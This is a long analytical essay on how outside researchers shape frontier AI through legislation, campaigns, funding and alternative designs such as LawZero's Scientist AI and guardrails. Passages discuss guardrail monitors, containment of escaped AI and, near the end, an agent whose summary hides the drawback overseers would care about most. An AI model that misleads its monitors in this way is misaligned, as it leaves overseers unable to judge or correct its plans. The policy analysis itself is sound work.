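Outside experts have had the most direct influence where they helped draft the rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can show that they comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Christoph Winter, served as a legal adviser to the European AI Office on the code.

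Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, test their models against it and report serious incidents. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act apply either way.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has similar requirements. Its main duties fall on companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

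The frameworks in these laws closely resemble the responsible scaling policies that METR's staff prototyped in 2023. The labs adopted such policies voluntarily, and legislators then made a version of them compulsory. This is probably the clearest effect that outside alignment researchers have had on legislation.

Stronger proposals failed. Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE that barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed in negotiations.

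The requirements that survived are mostly to publish plans and report accidents. Under SB 53, a company must follow its framework but may weaken it by publishing the change and the reasons for it. The law wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its 2023 promise to stop training if safeguards weren't ready. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. In the table's terms, the law is probably worth much less than a point.

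Some campaigners want outsiders to check whether AI developers follow their own safety policies. Transformer reports that in April 2026 AVERI, a group that promotes auditing of AI companies, endorsed an Illinois bill to check this. That month, Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a federal bill that would override state AI laws.

The EU has also postponed part of its Act. Rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. The Commission said it proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

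Outside alignment researchers appear to have had little to do with the delay, which left the separate duties on general-purpose models in place. The delay could still hurt an outside builder. Banks and hospitals are likely early customers for a guardrail such as LawZero's, and a legal duty to control the risks of their AI systems would have given some of them a reason to buy one.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

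Staff at ControlAI, which Leahy joined after Conjecture wound down, write to legislators they don't know, who have often never heard that superintelligence might cause human extinction. They explain the risk in a meeting and ask the legislators to support a public statement. The British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentary staff and some MPs warned early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but she kept the word in. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and the next thirty or forty came steadily, one briefing at a time. After that, recruitment sped up as supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

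*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain. It reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed on to the campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the outreach, and nearly half of the lawmakers they met who hadn't already supported the campaign did so afterwards.

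ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the assessment considers its closest equivalent. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the assessment does, which would lower ControlAI's rate to about 75 a year, still faster than Zero Hour's. Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Their numbers measure recruitment well enough, but not how many signatories would vote against their own party's leadership to pass a law.

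Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel used ControlAI's advice to draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it and seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

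Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. Two months later, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that another ControlAI supporter would lead a debate on the subject. Ministers hadn't settled on a plan of their own. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government hopes to lead the world on regulation but can't agree on which risks to address.

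ControlAI has therefore changed what British politicians discuss, but not yet what a lab must do. It has begun the same work in Canada, where it has one staff member and its briefings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Leahy, the alignment researcher David Krueger and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute testified, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Researchers supply much of the evidence for these campaigns, and García Martínez thinks more of them should present it in person. Several of her colleagues have technical backgrounds and brief lawmakers well.

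### Open letters and the Security Council

Scientists can also appeal to governments and the public at once. In 2025, more than 200 experts and public figures called for international "red lines" that would prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, such as a system copying itself without human intervention. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* notes that they suggested several paths to a treaty without insisting on a particular path. Their deadline year, 2026, is almost over, and governments have not agreed on a binding treaty.

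The October 2026 letter from more than 400 scientists was narrower. Its signatories want an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that keep an AI inside its test environment. Developers would report every failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who signed it, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security.

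It is hard to credit the letter with any change so far. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" to oversee testing and release and collect incident reports. The summer's hacking incidents had probably done more than any letter to make governments receptive. But a specific request, unlike a general warning, gives a sympathetic minister something to propose.

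Bengio made the fullest case for international rules on 23 September, when he addressed the UN Security Council. He argued that no country can contain the risk alone, since an escaped AI wouldn't respect borders. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked for the following:

- Developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and also that it is safe to deploy.
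- Governments license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Developers carry liability insurance.
- Developers report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system.
- Countries work together on AI that is safe by design, and guarantee it through international agreements.

He also told the Council not to accept that the companies are trapped in a race. The companies say they would slow down if they could. He replied that they can, but that nobody should count on them to do it. He would presumably say that the payoffs in the table come partly from the companies' own choices. Regulation makes sense whether or not the companies are trapped.

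The heads of the two leading labs agreed with parts of this case. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring risk and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify compliance.

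The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. China called for shared governance, but the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States can veto Council resolutions, and an agreement without it would not cover the leading labs, which are based there. ARIA had already come to doubt that countries would agree on gatekeepers in time.

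### The American framework of June 2026

By then, the same American government had taken more control over the country's labs than almost anyone had expected. An executive order of 2 June directed officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that compulsory licensing would have needed either existing legal authority, which the order didn't invoke, or a new law from Congress.

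Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two strongest models off the market. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and told officials which partners would receive the model. OpenAI released it widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

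Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. He made the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare. He writes that a company that has watched the government withdraw a rival's models will treat a request as an order, even though no single step creates a licence. The framework remains secret, and Conner notes in the Lawfare article that outsiders don't even know which models it covers.

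Outside alignment researchers had little visible part in Trump's executive order on AI testing. Conner traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Safety advocates may have had allies in the White House, but observers disagreed about how much they had won. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a fairly major victory for the administration's safety advocates. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that supporters of faster development were still in charge.

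The episode shows how little an alignment researcher may gain even when a government acts quickly. The officials worried mainly about hacking and who could use the models, and a model with dangerous goals might satisfy them on both counts. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't suggest a better test.

Conner also worries about abuse, such as officials secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but only with public disclosure and review by the courts.

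### Requiring a design that does not exist

At a UN meeting the same week as his speech, Bengio said that serious risk requires an AI with a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his view that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, some AIs will almost certainly be clever enough to get through our defences.

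A law can limit an AI's capability by banning superintelligence, and can change its surroundings by requiring containment or a guardrail. Legislators can't yet do anything about an AI's goals, because they would have to require a training method that reliably avoids bad ones, and nobody has invented one.

Laws sometimes force an invention. In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within a few years, before they had a practical way to do it. By 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters. Inspectors could measure exhaust pollutants, but there is no accepted test for a model's goals, so a law that demanded 90% less misalignment would mostly reward companies for scoring well on whatever test it used.

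A working alternative would let regulators require more of AI companies. Today they could require companies to monitor their agents, but they would have to guess how good a monitor can be. If LawZero showed that its guardrail caught 95% of harmful actions while blocking one harmless action in a thousand, a regulator could make those figures the minimum standard. Each lab could then meet it with LawZero's guardrail or a better one of its own.

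A complete system would change more. Bengio wants developers to prove that a system is safe to train, but there is no finished model to test before training, so the proof has to be about the training method. The theorem behind Scientist AI is an attempt at such a proof, since it bounds the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor. If researchers could show that the quantities in the bound were small, a licensing body could ask every developer for a similarly strong argument. Without a working example, labs could say the standard was impossible to meet, and legislators would probably believe them.

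An alternative AI system could matter in court even without a new law. In many American states, someone injured by a badly designed product must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. Courts have not settled how far this rule applies to AI models. If it does apply, a lab whose agent caused a disaster would have a much weaker defense once a safer, similarly useful design was available, and its insurers would know that in advance.

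A ban such as Sobel's would give LawZero more time, so outside builders have a reason to care about politics. Campaigners also have a reason to care about research, because a successful LawZero would give legislators something to permit when they decided what should follow the ban.

### Slow laws, captured regulators and outdated rules

The most obvious objection is that legislation takes too long. Friends of the Earth ran the most successful campaign in lgonza's comparison. It had at least 120 staff, and the public already accepted climate change, but it still needed three and a half years to get the Climate Change Act passed. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete kept growing tenfold each year, it would grow about 3,000-fold in that time.

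Campaigners reply that governments move quickly after a shock and adopt whatever proposals are ready. To prepare for this, ControlAI wrote a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. Legislators can also give a regulator the power to update technical rules without seeking their approval each time. These steps shorten the wait for a good law but don't guarantee one.

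Another objection is that the companies will end up writing the rules. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. lgonza admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to set up a standards body, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). If governments simply adopted its standards, the law would be letting the labs assess their own work.

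That is a reason for outside experts to take part in drafting, as they did in Europe. Staying away would leave the drafting to the companies. Working directly with the labs does not avoid the problem either, because an evaluator invited into a company depends on its goodwill more than a regulator does.

Rules can also lock in current methods. A well-meant law could require every developer to train its models on human ratings until they refuse dangerous requests. That might improve today's chatbots, but it would outlaw Scientist AI, the main competitor to the labs' approach, because Scientist AI's design excludes any training signal based on how people react to its answers.

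Legislators could instead set a limit on harm and let developers choose how to meet it, but they would again need a test that models can't game. SB 53 avoids the problem by letting each company write its own framework, but this also lets the company decide how strict to be. A better compromise might be to require today's best practices and exempt any developer that can show independent experts that its system is at least as safe without those practices. Outside builders would have to ask legislators to include that exemption when drafting the law, probably years before the builders had a finished system that could use it.

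## What each route costs

A builder must raise enough money to last until its system is finished, which may take years. LawZero had about US$30 million when it launched in June 2025, and by September 2026 two governments had promised it up to C$300 million (about US$215 million) more. Evaluators and campaigners can work with much less money because they don't have to train a model.

### LawZero's funding since its launch

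LawZero started with 15 researchers. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists its first donors as the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that Bengio told Axios the money would last about 18 months, or until about December 2026. Spending US$30 million in that time means US$20 million a year, far more than 15 salaries, so he presumably expected to hire quickly and rent computing power.

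In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms, bringing the total raised to more than US$35 million (LawZero, 2025). LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*), but the change in the total suggests about US$5 million at most.

In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero was starting a campaign to fund more than 200 staff but couldn't yet say how much it wanted to raise. In July, NVIDIA gave LawZero computing resources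 of unstated value.

The two governments announced their commitment on 16 September at a conference in Montréal. It came with several terms:

- The C$300 million is a ceiling. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, and LawZero's own announcement both say "up to".
- Germany is paying half, or about €100 million. Its digital ministry says this will support research and development at LawZero's new German site, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*.
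- LawZero will open an office in Berlin.
- It will set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, as Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

Bengio has estimated that a frontier-scale model costs billions, so the public money can fund a large research programme but not a competitor to Claude or GPT. He plans to raise billions more.

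### What C$300 million can buy

Suppose LawZero reaches 200 staff, each costing US$200,000 a year including office space and taxes, for a total of US$40 million a year. If LawZero received the full US$215 million and spread it over three years, it would have about US$32 million a year left for computing. Over five years, it would have only about US$3 million a year left. Donations would add to this, but the commitment alone can't fund both a large team and a lot of computing for long.

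LawZero's whole public commitment would pay for roughly one and a half frontier training runs at the threshold set by California's SB 53, with nothing left for salaries. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One of NVIDIA's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run at the threshold would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips. At US$2 per chip-hour, it would cost about US$140 million.

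The most capable models of 2026 have probably used much more computing power than that. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass US$1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A lab must also pay for the experiments before a successful run, including failed ones.

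In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at US$100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so this is about US$274 million a day. Canada and Germany's commitment, which has to last LawZero for years, equals about 19 hours of that revenue.

The two companies spend much of their revenue on serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates what they could put into a single model. Still, it is hard to imagine LawZero outspending them, even with a few billion dollars more. The labs could also match the whole commitment with a day's sales, so a lack of money isn't what stops them from trying LawZero's method themselves.

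A proof of concept is far cheaper than a frontier model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of California's threshold. On the same assumptions, that costs about US$130,000.

LawZero's method would cost more than this because software must first rewrite the training text into facts and claims. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If another 8-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, and the new text was as long as the old, this step would raise the cost by about two-thirds. LawZero would also need an ordinary model of the same size for comparison, bringing the total to around US$350,000. Even if failed attempts and training the generator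 multiplied that by 100, the resulting US$35 million would be well within LawZero's means.

A guardrail doesn't need a frontier training run either, but it must be capable enough to understand what the agent is doing. Its largest cost may be running the checks, which the company running the agent would normally pay for instead of LawZero.

### Evaluators, campaigners and individual researchers

In October 2024, METR announced its largest published award, about US$17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools donations from several philanthropists. LawZero's public commitment is more than 12 times that amount.

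A single assessment costs even less. METR's study of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or a little over half a person-year. If an evaluator costs US$300,000 a year, that is about US$160,000. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI involved six staff for four months, which would come to about US$600,000 if they all worked on it full-time.

These prices are low partly because the labs pay the largest expense, which is training the models. METR and Apollo study those models, often on the labs' computers and with help from lab employees. If a lab refused to give that access, an evaluator couldn't buy it. The estimates also leave out the years METR spent developing its methods and earning enough trust to get access.

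ControlAI's British campaign was similarly cheap. About three full-time staff recruited 125 parliamentarians as supporters between September 2024 and May 2026, which took about five person-years of work. At £100,000 per person-year, that is £500,000, or £4,000 per supporter. This excludes the cost of colleagues who wrote the briefings and ran the wider campaign.

But getting a signature takes much less work than getting a law passed. Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff during its three-and-a-half-year campaign for the Climate Change Act. If only a quarter of them worked on it, the campaign took 105 person-years, about 20 times as much as ControlAI's parliamentary outreach has taken so far.

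Individual researchers can also develop methods for labs to adopt, without founding an organisation. In July 2025, Canada joined a British-led project that offers grants of up to C$1.8 million for alignment research. Government of Canada (2025) says the project also provides dedicated computing power for experiments that universities usually can't run, and private investment for commercial ideas. Bengio is on the project's advisory board. Governments could have made 166 grants of the maximum size with C$300 million. Those grants would be less likely to all depend on a single mistaken idea, but none would be large enough to build a complete Scientist AI.

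The table compares these efforts. Amounts marked "est." come from the calculations above and cover only the staff or computing described there.

| Effort | Money | Computing power | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero at launch, June 2025 | Nearly US$30m | Bought from the same budget | 15 | About 18 months |
| LawZero, September 2026 | Up to C$300m (about US$215m) | Dedicated infrastructure, plus NVIDIA's gift | About 40 in July; campaign aims for over 200 | First products planned for 2027 |
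| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | £59m, including £18m since moved to tools | Existing models | Mostly funded teams elsewhere | Four years |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | US$160,000 (est.) | Anthropic's models | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | US$600,000 (est.) | OpenAI's models | 6 | Four months |
| ControlAI's British outreach, to May 2026 | £500,000 (est.) | Hardly any | About 3 | 20 months |
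| One training run at California's threshold | US$140m (est.) | 10²⁶ calculations | Not counted | A month on 100,000 chips |

The spending in each row pays for something different, so the cheapest option isn't necessarily the best value. METR's US$160,000 paid for an estimate of how quickly one company was progressing, whereas LawZero hopes to produce a technology that other people can use for decades. The table does show how little it costs to attempt the influence route. A donor with US$1 million could pay for an entire assessment, but the same money would cover only about five days of LawZero's work if LawZero spent its full public commitment over three years.

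### What donors, governments and chip makers may want

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be a check on Google. It couldn't raise the billions it needed for training as a nonprofit, so it created a subsidiary that could offer investors a limited profit, as PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* recounts. If LawZero trains a frontier-scale model, it will face much the same problem.

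Investors do pay for alternatives to today's models. In March 2026, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, raised US$1.03 billion for a start-up less than three months old, which promises AI that copes better with the real world than ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the backers included NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. That single round was almost five times LawZero's public commitment. But LeCun's investors own part of the company and will expect a return, which is the pressure Bengio wanted to avoid.

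LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that it is insulated from market and government pressure. Its claim about markets still looks sound, but its claim about governments is harder to defend now that two governments have promised about six times as much as LawZero had raised from donors by August 2025. Although they can't buy shares in LawZero, they could put pressure on it by declining to renew their funding.

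Both governments have goals beyond safety. In their February declaration, they aim to expand computing infrastructure, commercialise research and reduce strategic dependence on other countries, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). When Solomon announced the money in September, he said it would help build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms".

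These aims fit LawZero's well enough for now, since LawZero needs computers and Canada wants them on its own soil. They could diverge later. Giving the guardrail to OpenAI and Anthropic for free might reduce risk the most, while a minister might prefer a product that Canadian and German companies could sell. Splitting the team between Montréal and Berlin could also slow the research, although it would make hiring in Europe easier.

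NVIDIA is also an awkward donor because it makes most of its money selling chips for the kind of AI development that Bengio wants to slow down. Its gift of computing time doesn't give it control over LawZero's research, and there is no sign that it has asked for any, but losing that computing time would hurt LawZero. The new infrastructure should make LawZero less dependent on a single donor, even if LawZero buys NVIDIA's chips.

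Private donors also have ties to the labs. Tallinn, whose gift helped launch LawZero, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. A critic who discounts METR because of its friends at Anthropic should therefore look at the builders' supporters too. Tallinn has supported work on AI risk for many years, though, so his tie to Anthropic is no reason to suspect his gift.

Groups that try to influence frontier labs often depend on partners who are harder to replace than those of groups building alternatives. LawZero could look for another government if Canada withdrew its support. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could study another company, but nobody else could show it what was happening inside Anthropic. Campaigners depend least on any particular partner. ControlAI needs donors and a few willing politicians, and can start again with different politicians after an election.

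### Researchers and years

Money is only useful to LawZero if it can find people to hire. It grew from 15 staff to about 40 in its first 13 months. Reaching 200 would mean hiring about 160 more, many with skills the labs also want. The labs can offer shares that may be worth a great deal and the chance to work on the strongest models. Bengio's October appeal to lab employees was therefore an attempt to recruit them as well as a moral argument.

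A new recruit's overall effect on safety work depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she leaves a team that makes frontier models more capable, safety work gains a researcher and capabilities work loses one. If she leaves METR or a lab's alignment team, LawZero gains a researcher at the expense of other safety work. Suppose a quarter of the 160 would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere. LawZero's growth would then take 40 people away from other safety work, more than six times the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI. LawZero's budget won't include that loss, though the trade could still be worthwhile.

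Influence work needs fewer people, but some of them are just as hard to find. An embedded assessor must understand frontier training well enough to notice what is missing from a company's account, and must be willing to publish it. Such people could usually earn far more at the company they are assessing. ControlAI can recruit much more widely, since most of its work in Parliament requires persistence and clear explanation more than machine-learning experience.

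Builders also wait longest for results. LawZero expects to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, about two years after its launch. The timing within that year matters because, if the current trend holds, agents in December will be able to finish tasks about eight times as long as those they could finish in January. A guardrail designed for January's agents may therefore struggle with December's.

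For now, LawZero's funders have little more to judge than its mathematics and the growth of its team. METR's funders can read an assessment after a few months, and ControlAI's can count supporters every week. Early results like these help funders stop paying for work that is going badly. But funders may also be tempted to prefer whatever is easiest to count, even though a list of signatures can grow for years without making any AI system safer.

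LawZero could shorten the wait by publishing its planned comparison of small models first. The final runs would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, making this among the cheapest things it does. A good result would help it raise the billions Bengio wants. If the result were bad, Canada and Germany would have reason to ask hard questions before paying out the full C$300 million.

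## Whether a safer system must match the frontier

LawZero can't outspend the frontier labs, so it matters a lot how closely a safer system must match theirs. That depends on what the system is for. A replacement for Claude or GPT must be about as useful as the best agent a customer could otherwise buy. A guardrail only has to judge actions well, quickly and cheaply enough that companies keep using it. A proof of concept only has to convince someone who could build the full system.

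### Three standards and three designs

The table sets out what each design would have to achieve to meet each standard.

| | Replacement | Guardrail | Proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A predictor near the frontier, plus a safe way of acting on its answers | A predictor that recognises harm in the work of a stronger agent | Small models that are more honest than ordinary ones of the same size, and as capable |
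| Safeguarded AI | A certified controller that beats existing ones, in fields that engineers can model | A proof checker, which can stay simple however strong the agent is | One verified system that withstands professional attackers |
| Cognitive emulation | Readable steps that do the work frontier agents do | Fixed limits in ordinary code, such as a cap on payments, around any model | Published scores for one such system beside those of an ordinary model |

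The labs' lead hardly affects the proofs of concept, because each compares a model built with a new method to an ordinary model of similar size. Conjecture never published scores from such a comparison, so its work fell short as a proof of concept, whatever the merits of its design. The amount of evidence needed depends on the audience. A legislator may accept a small working example, while a lab engineer will want to know whether the method still works on a model a thousand times larger.

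The standard for replacements is the hardest to meet, and there is an old argument that a system like Scientist AI can't meet it even in principle.

### Why predictors might lose to agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, leaving a person to decide whether to take it. He called this kind of system "tool AI". Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be both faster and more intelligent than tools.

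The argument about speed is that having a person approve each action limits how much a faster AI can help. If approval takes half the time needed for a financial trade, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the number of trades. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves, but players later mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

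This objection is strong against an AI that only advises people, but weaker against LawZero's guardrail, which would replace the approver with a fast predictor.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is more troubling for LawZero, because it applies to the predictor itself. A system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a compound breaks down, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests random temperatures, she needs roughly 1,000 tests. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she needs 10, because each test halves that range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that learns only from records other people happened to collect is like the chemist who tests at random.

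His best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself, discovered positions that no human game had contained, and became superhuman.

Data since then give Gwern some support. Epoch AI, a research group, compares reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, with models that lack this training. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, while the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Labs also changed their data and computing power over this period, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

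How much of this advantage LawZero would have to give up depends on what counts as acting. Gwern defines it very broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. Consequence invariance, LawZero's rule against training on the effects of a predictor's answers, allows both. It also allows a long search for better explanations of a fixed set of records. AlphaGo's self-play would be harder to fit within this rule, because it rewards moves for the wins they lead to.

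Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This is true of the best possible systems, provided the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. But a buyer can't use the proof to judge which of two real systems is safer, or which costs less to make trustworthy.

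### What a predictor could sell

A predictor could still do well in work where acting faster gains little. If a drug company spends 5% of its time choosing which compound to test next and 95% running the tests, an agent that chose instantly would speed up the process by only about 5%. The bottleneck is the laboratory, rather than the human as in trading, so better predictions about which compounds will work would be worth far more than quicker decisions. Quicker decisions matter more in software development, where a test often takes minutes.

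Gwern would answer that people mostly want results. A driver, for example, would rather be driven to the destination than get good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion page to the recent superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that labs build agents because users want them and because doing so makes business sense. So there is probably a real market for prediction, but a smaller one than the market Claude and GPT compete in.

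A specialised system can also beat more general ones at its own task. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and financial information, took a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on its own archives. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that the resulting model narrowly beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 for completeness and accuracy on tax, legal and news content, but trailed both by roughly 15 points for accuracy on material from the open web. Neither rival was the best model of 2026. Thomson Reuters also had data that other developers lacked, and a safer system without such an advantage would find it harder to do the same.

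Liability law can change which system companies buy. Suppose a frontier agent would earn a company $1 million a year and a safer one $900,000. Each year the frontier agent has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage and the safer one has a 0.1% chance, so the expected damage is $500,000 a year for the frontier agent and $50,000 for the safer one. If the company had to pay for that damage, it would expect to net $850,000 a year from the safer agent and only $500,000 from the frontier one.

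- If the company must pay for all the damage, it can expect to keep $500,000 with the frontier agent and $850,000 with the safer one.
- If it must pay for only a tenth, it can expect to keep $950,000 with the frontier agent and $895,000 with the safer one.

In this invented case, the safer agent is the better buy once the company bears more than about 22% of the damage. A small company may go bankrupt long before paying $50 million, so liability works better when the law also requires insurance. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

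LawZero could also add limited agency later, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, by having auditable code propose actions for the predictor to approve. This would suit customers who want a system that acts for them, but they would compare it with agents that can act without waiting for approval.

Gwern doubts that agency would stay within the limits designers set. A tool clever enough to plan well might discover dangerous intermediate goals and pursue them while planning. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents. LawZero tries to prevent that imitation by relabelling text as records of who said what. Only experiments can show whether this works in a large model.

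### When checking is easier than doing

A guardrail can be less capable than the agent it checks if checking an action takes less ability than thinking of it. Whether checking is easier, and by how much, depends on the task.

A machine proof checker clearly does not need to be as capable as the prover. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with 10 plausible moves at each step. Finding a sequence that works among the 10⁵⁰ possibilities takes great skill or luck. The checker reads only the sequence it receives and confirms 50 times that a step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Even a prover that became a thousand times more capable would be no better at getting an invalid step past a correct checker. It could still prove the wrong thing if people wrote a poor specification.

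Checking a plan is not much easier than making it when harm depends on the plan's long-term effects. For example, an agent might advise a hospital group to close its two medicine warehouses and sign a ten-year contract with a single supplier. To judge the danger, the guardrail must predict whether the supplier will raise its prices, whether competitors will survive without the hospitals' business, and what would happen in an epidemic. The agent made the same forecasts to produce the plan. The guardrail must also decide before the plan is carried out, because the warehouses will be gone by the time a shortage occurs.

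A summary written by the agent may not help. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, who points out that the agent can leave out the drawback people would care about most, or make it sound as attractive as possible.

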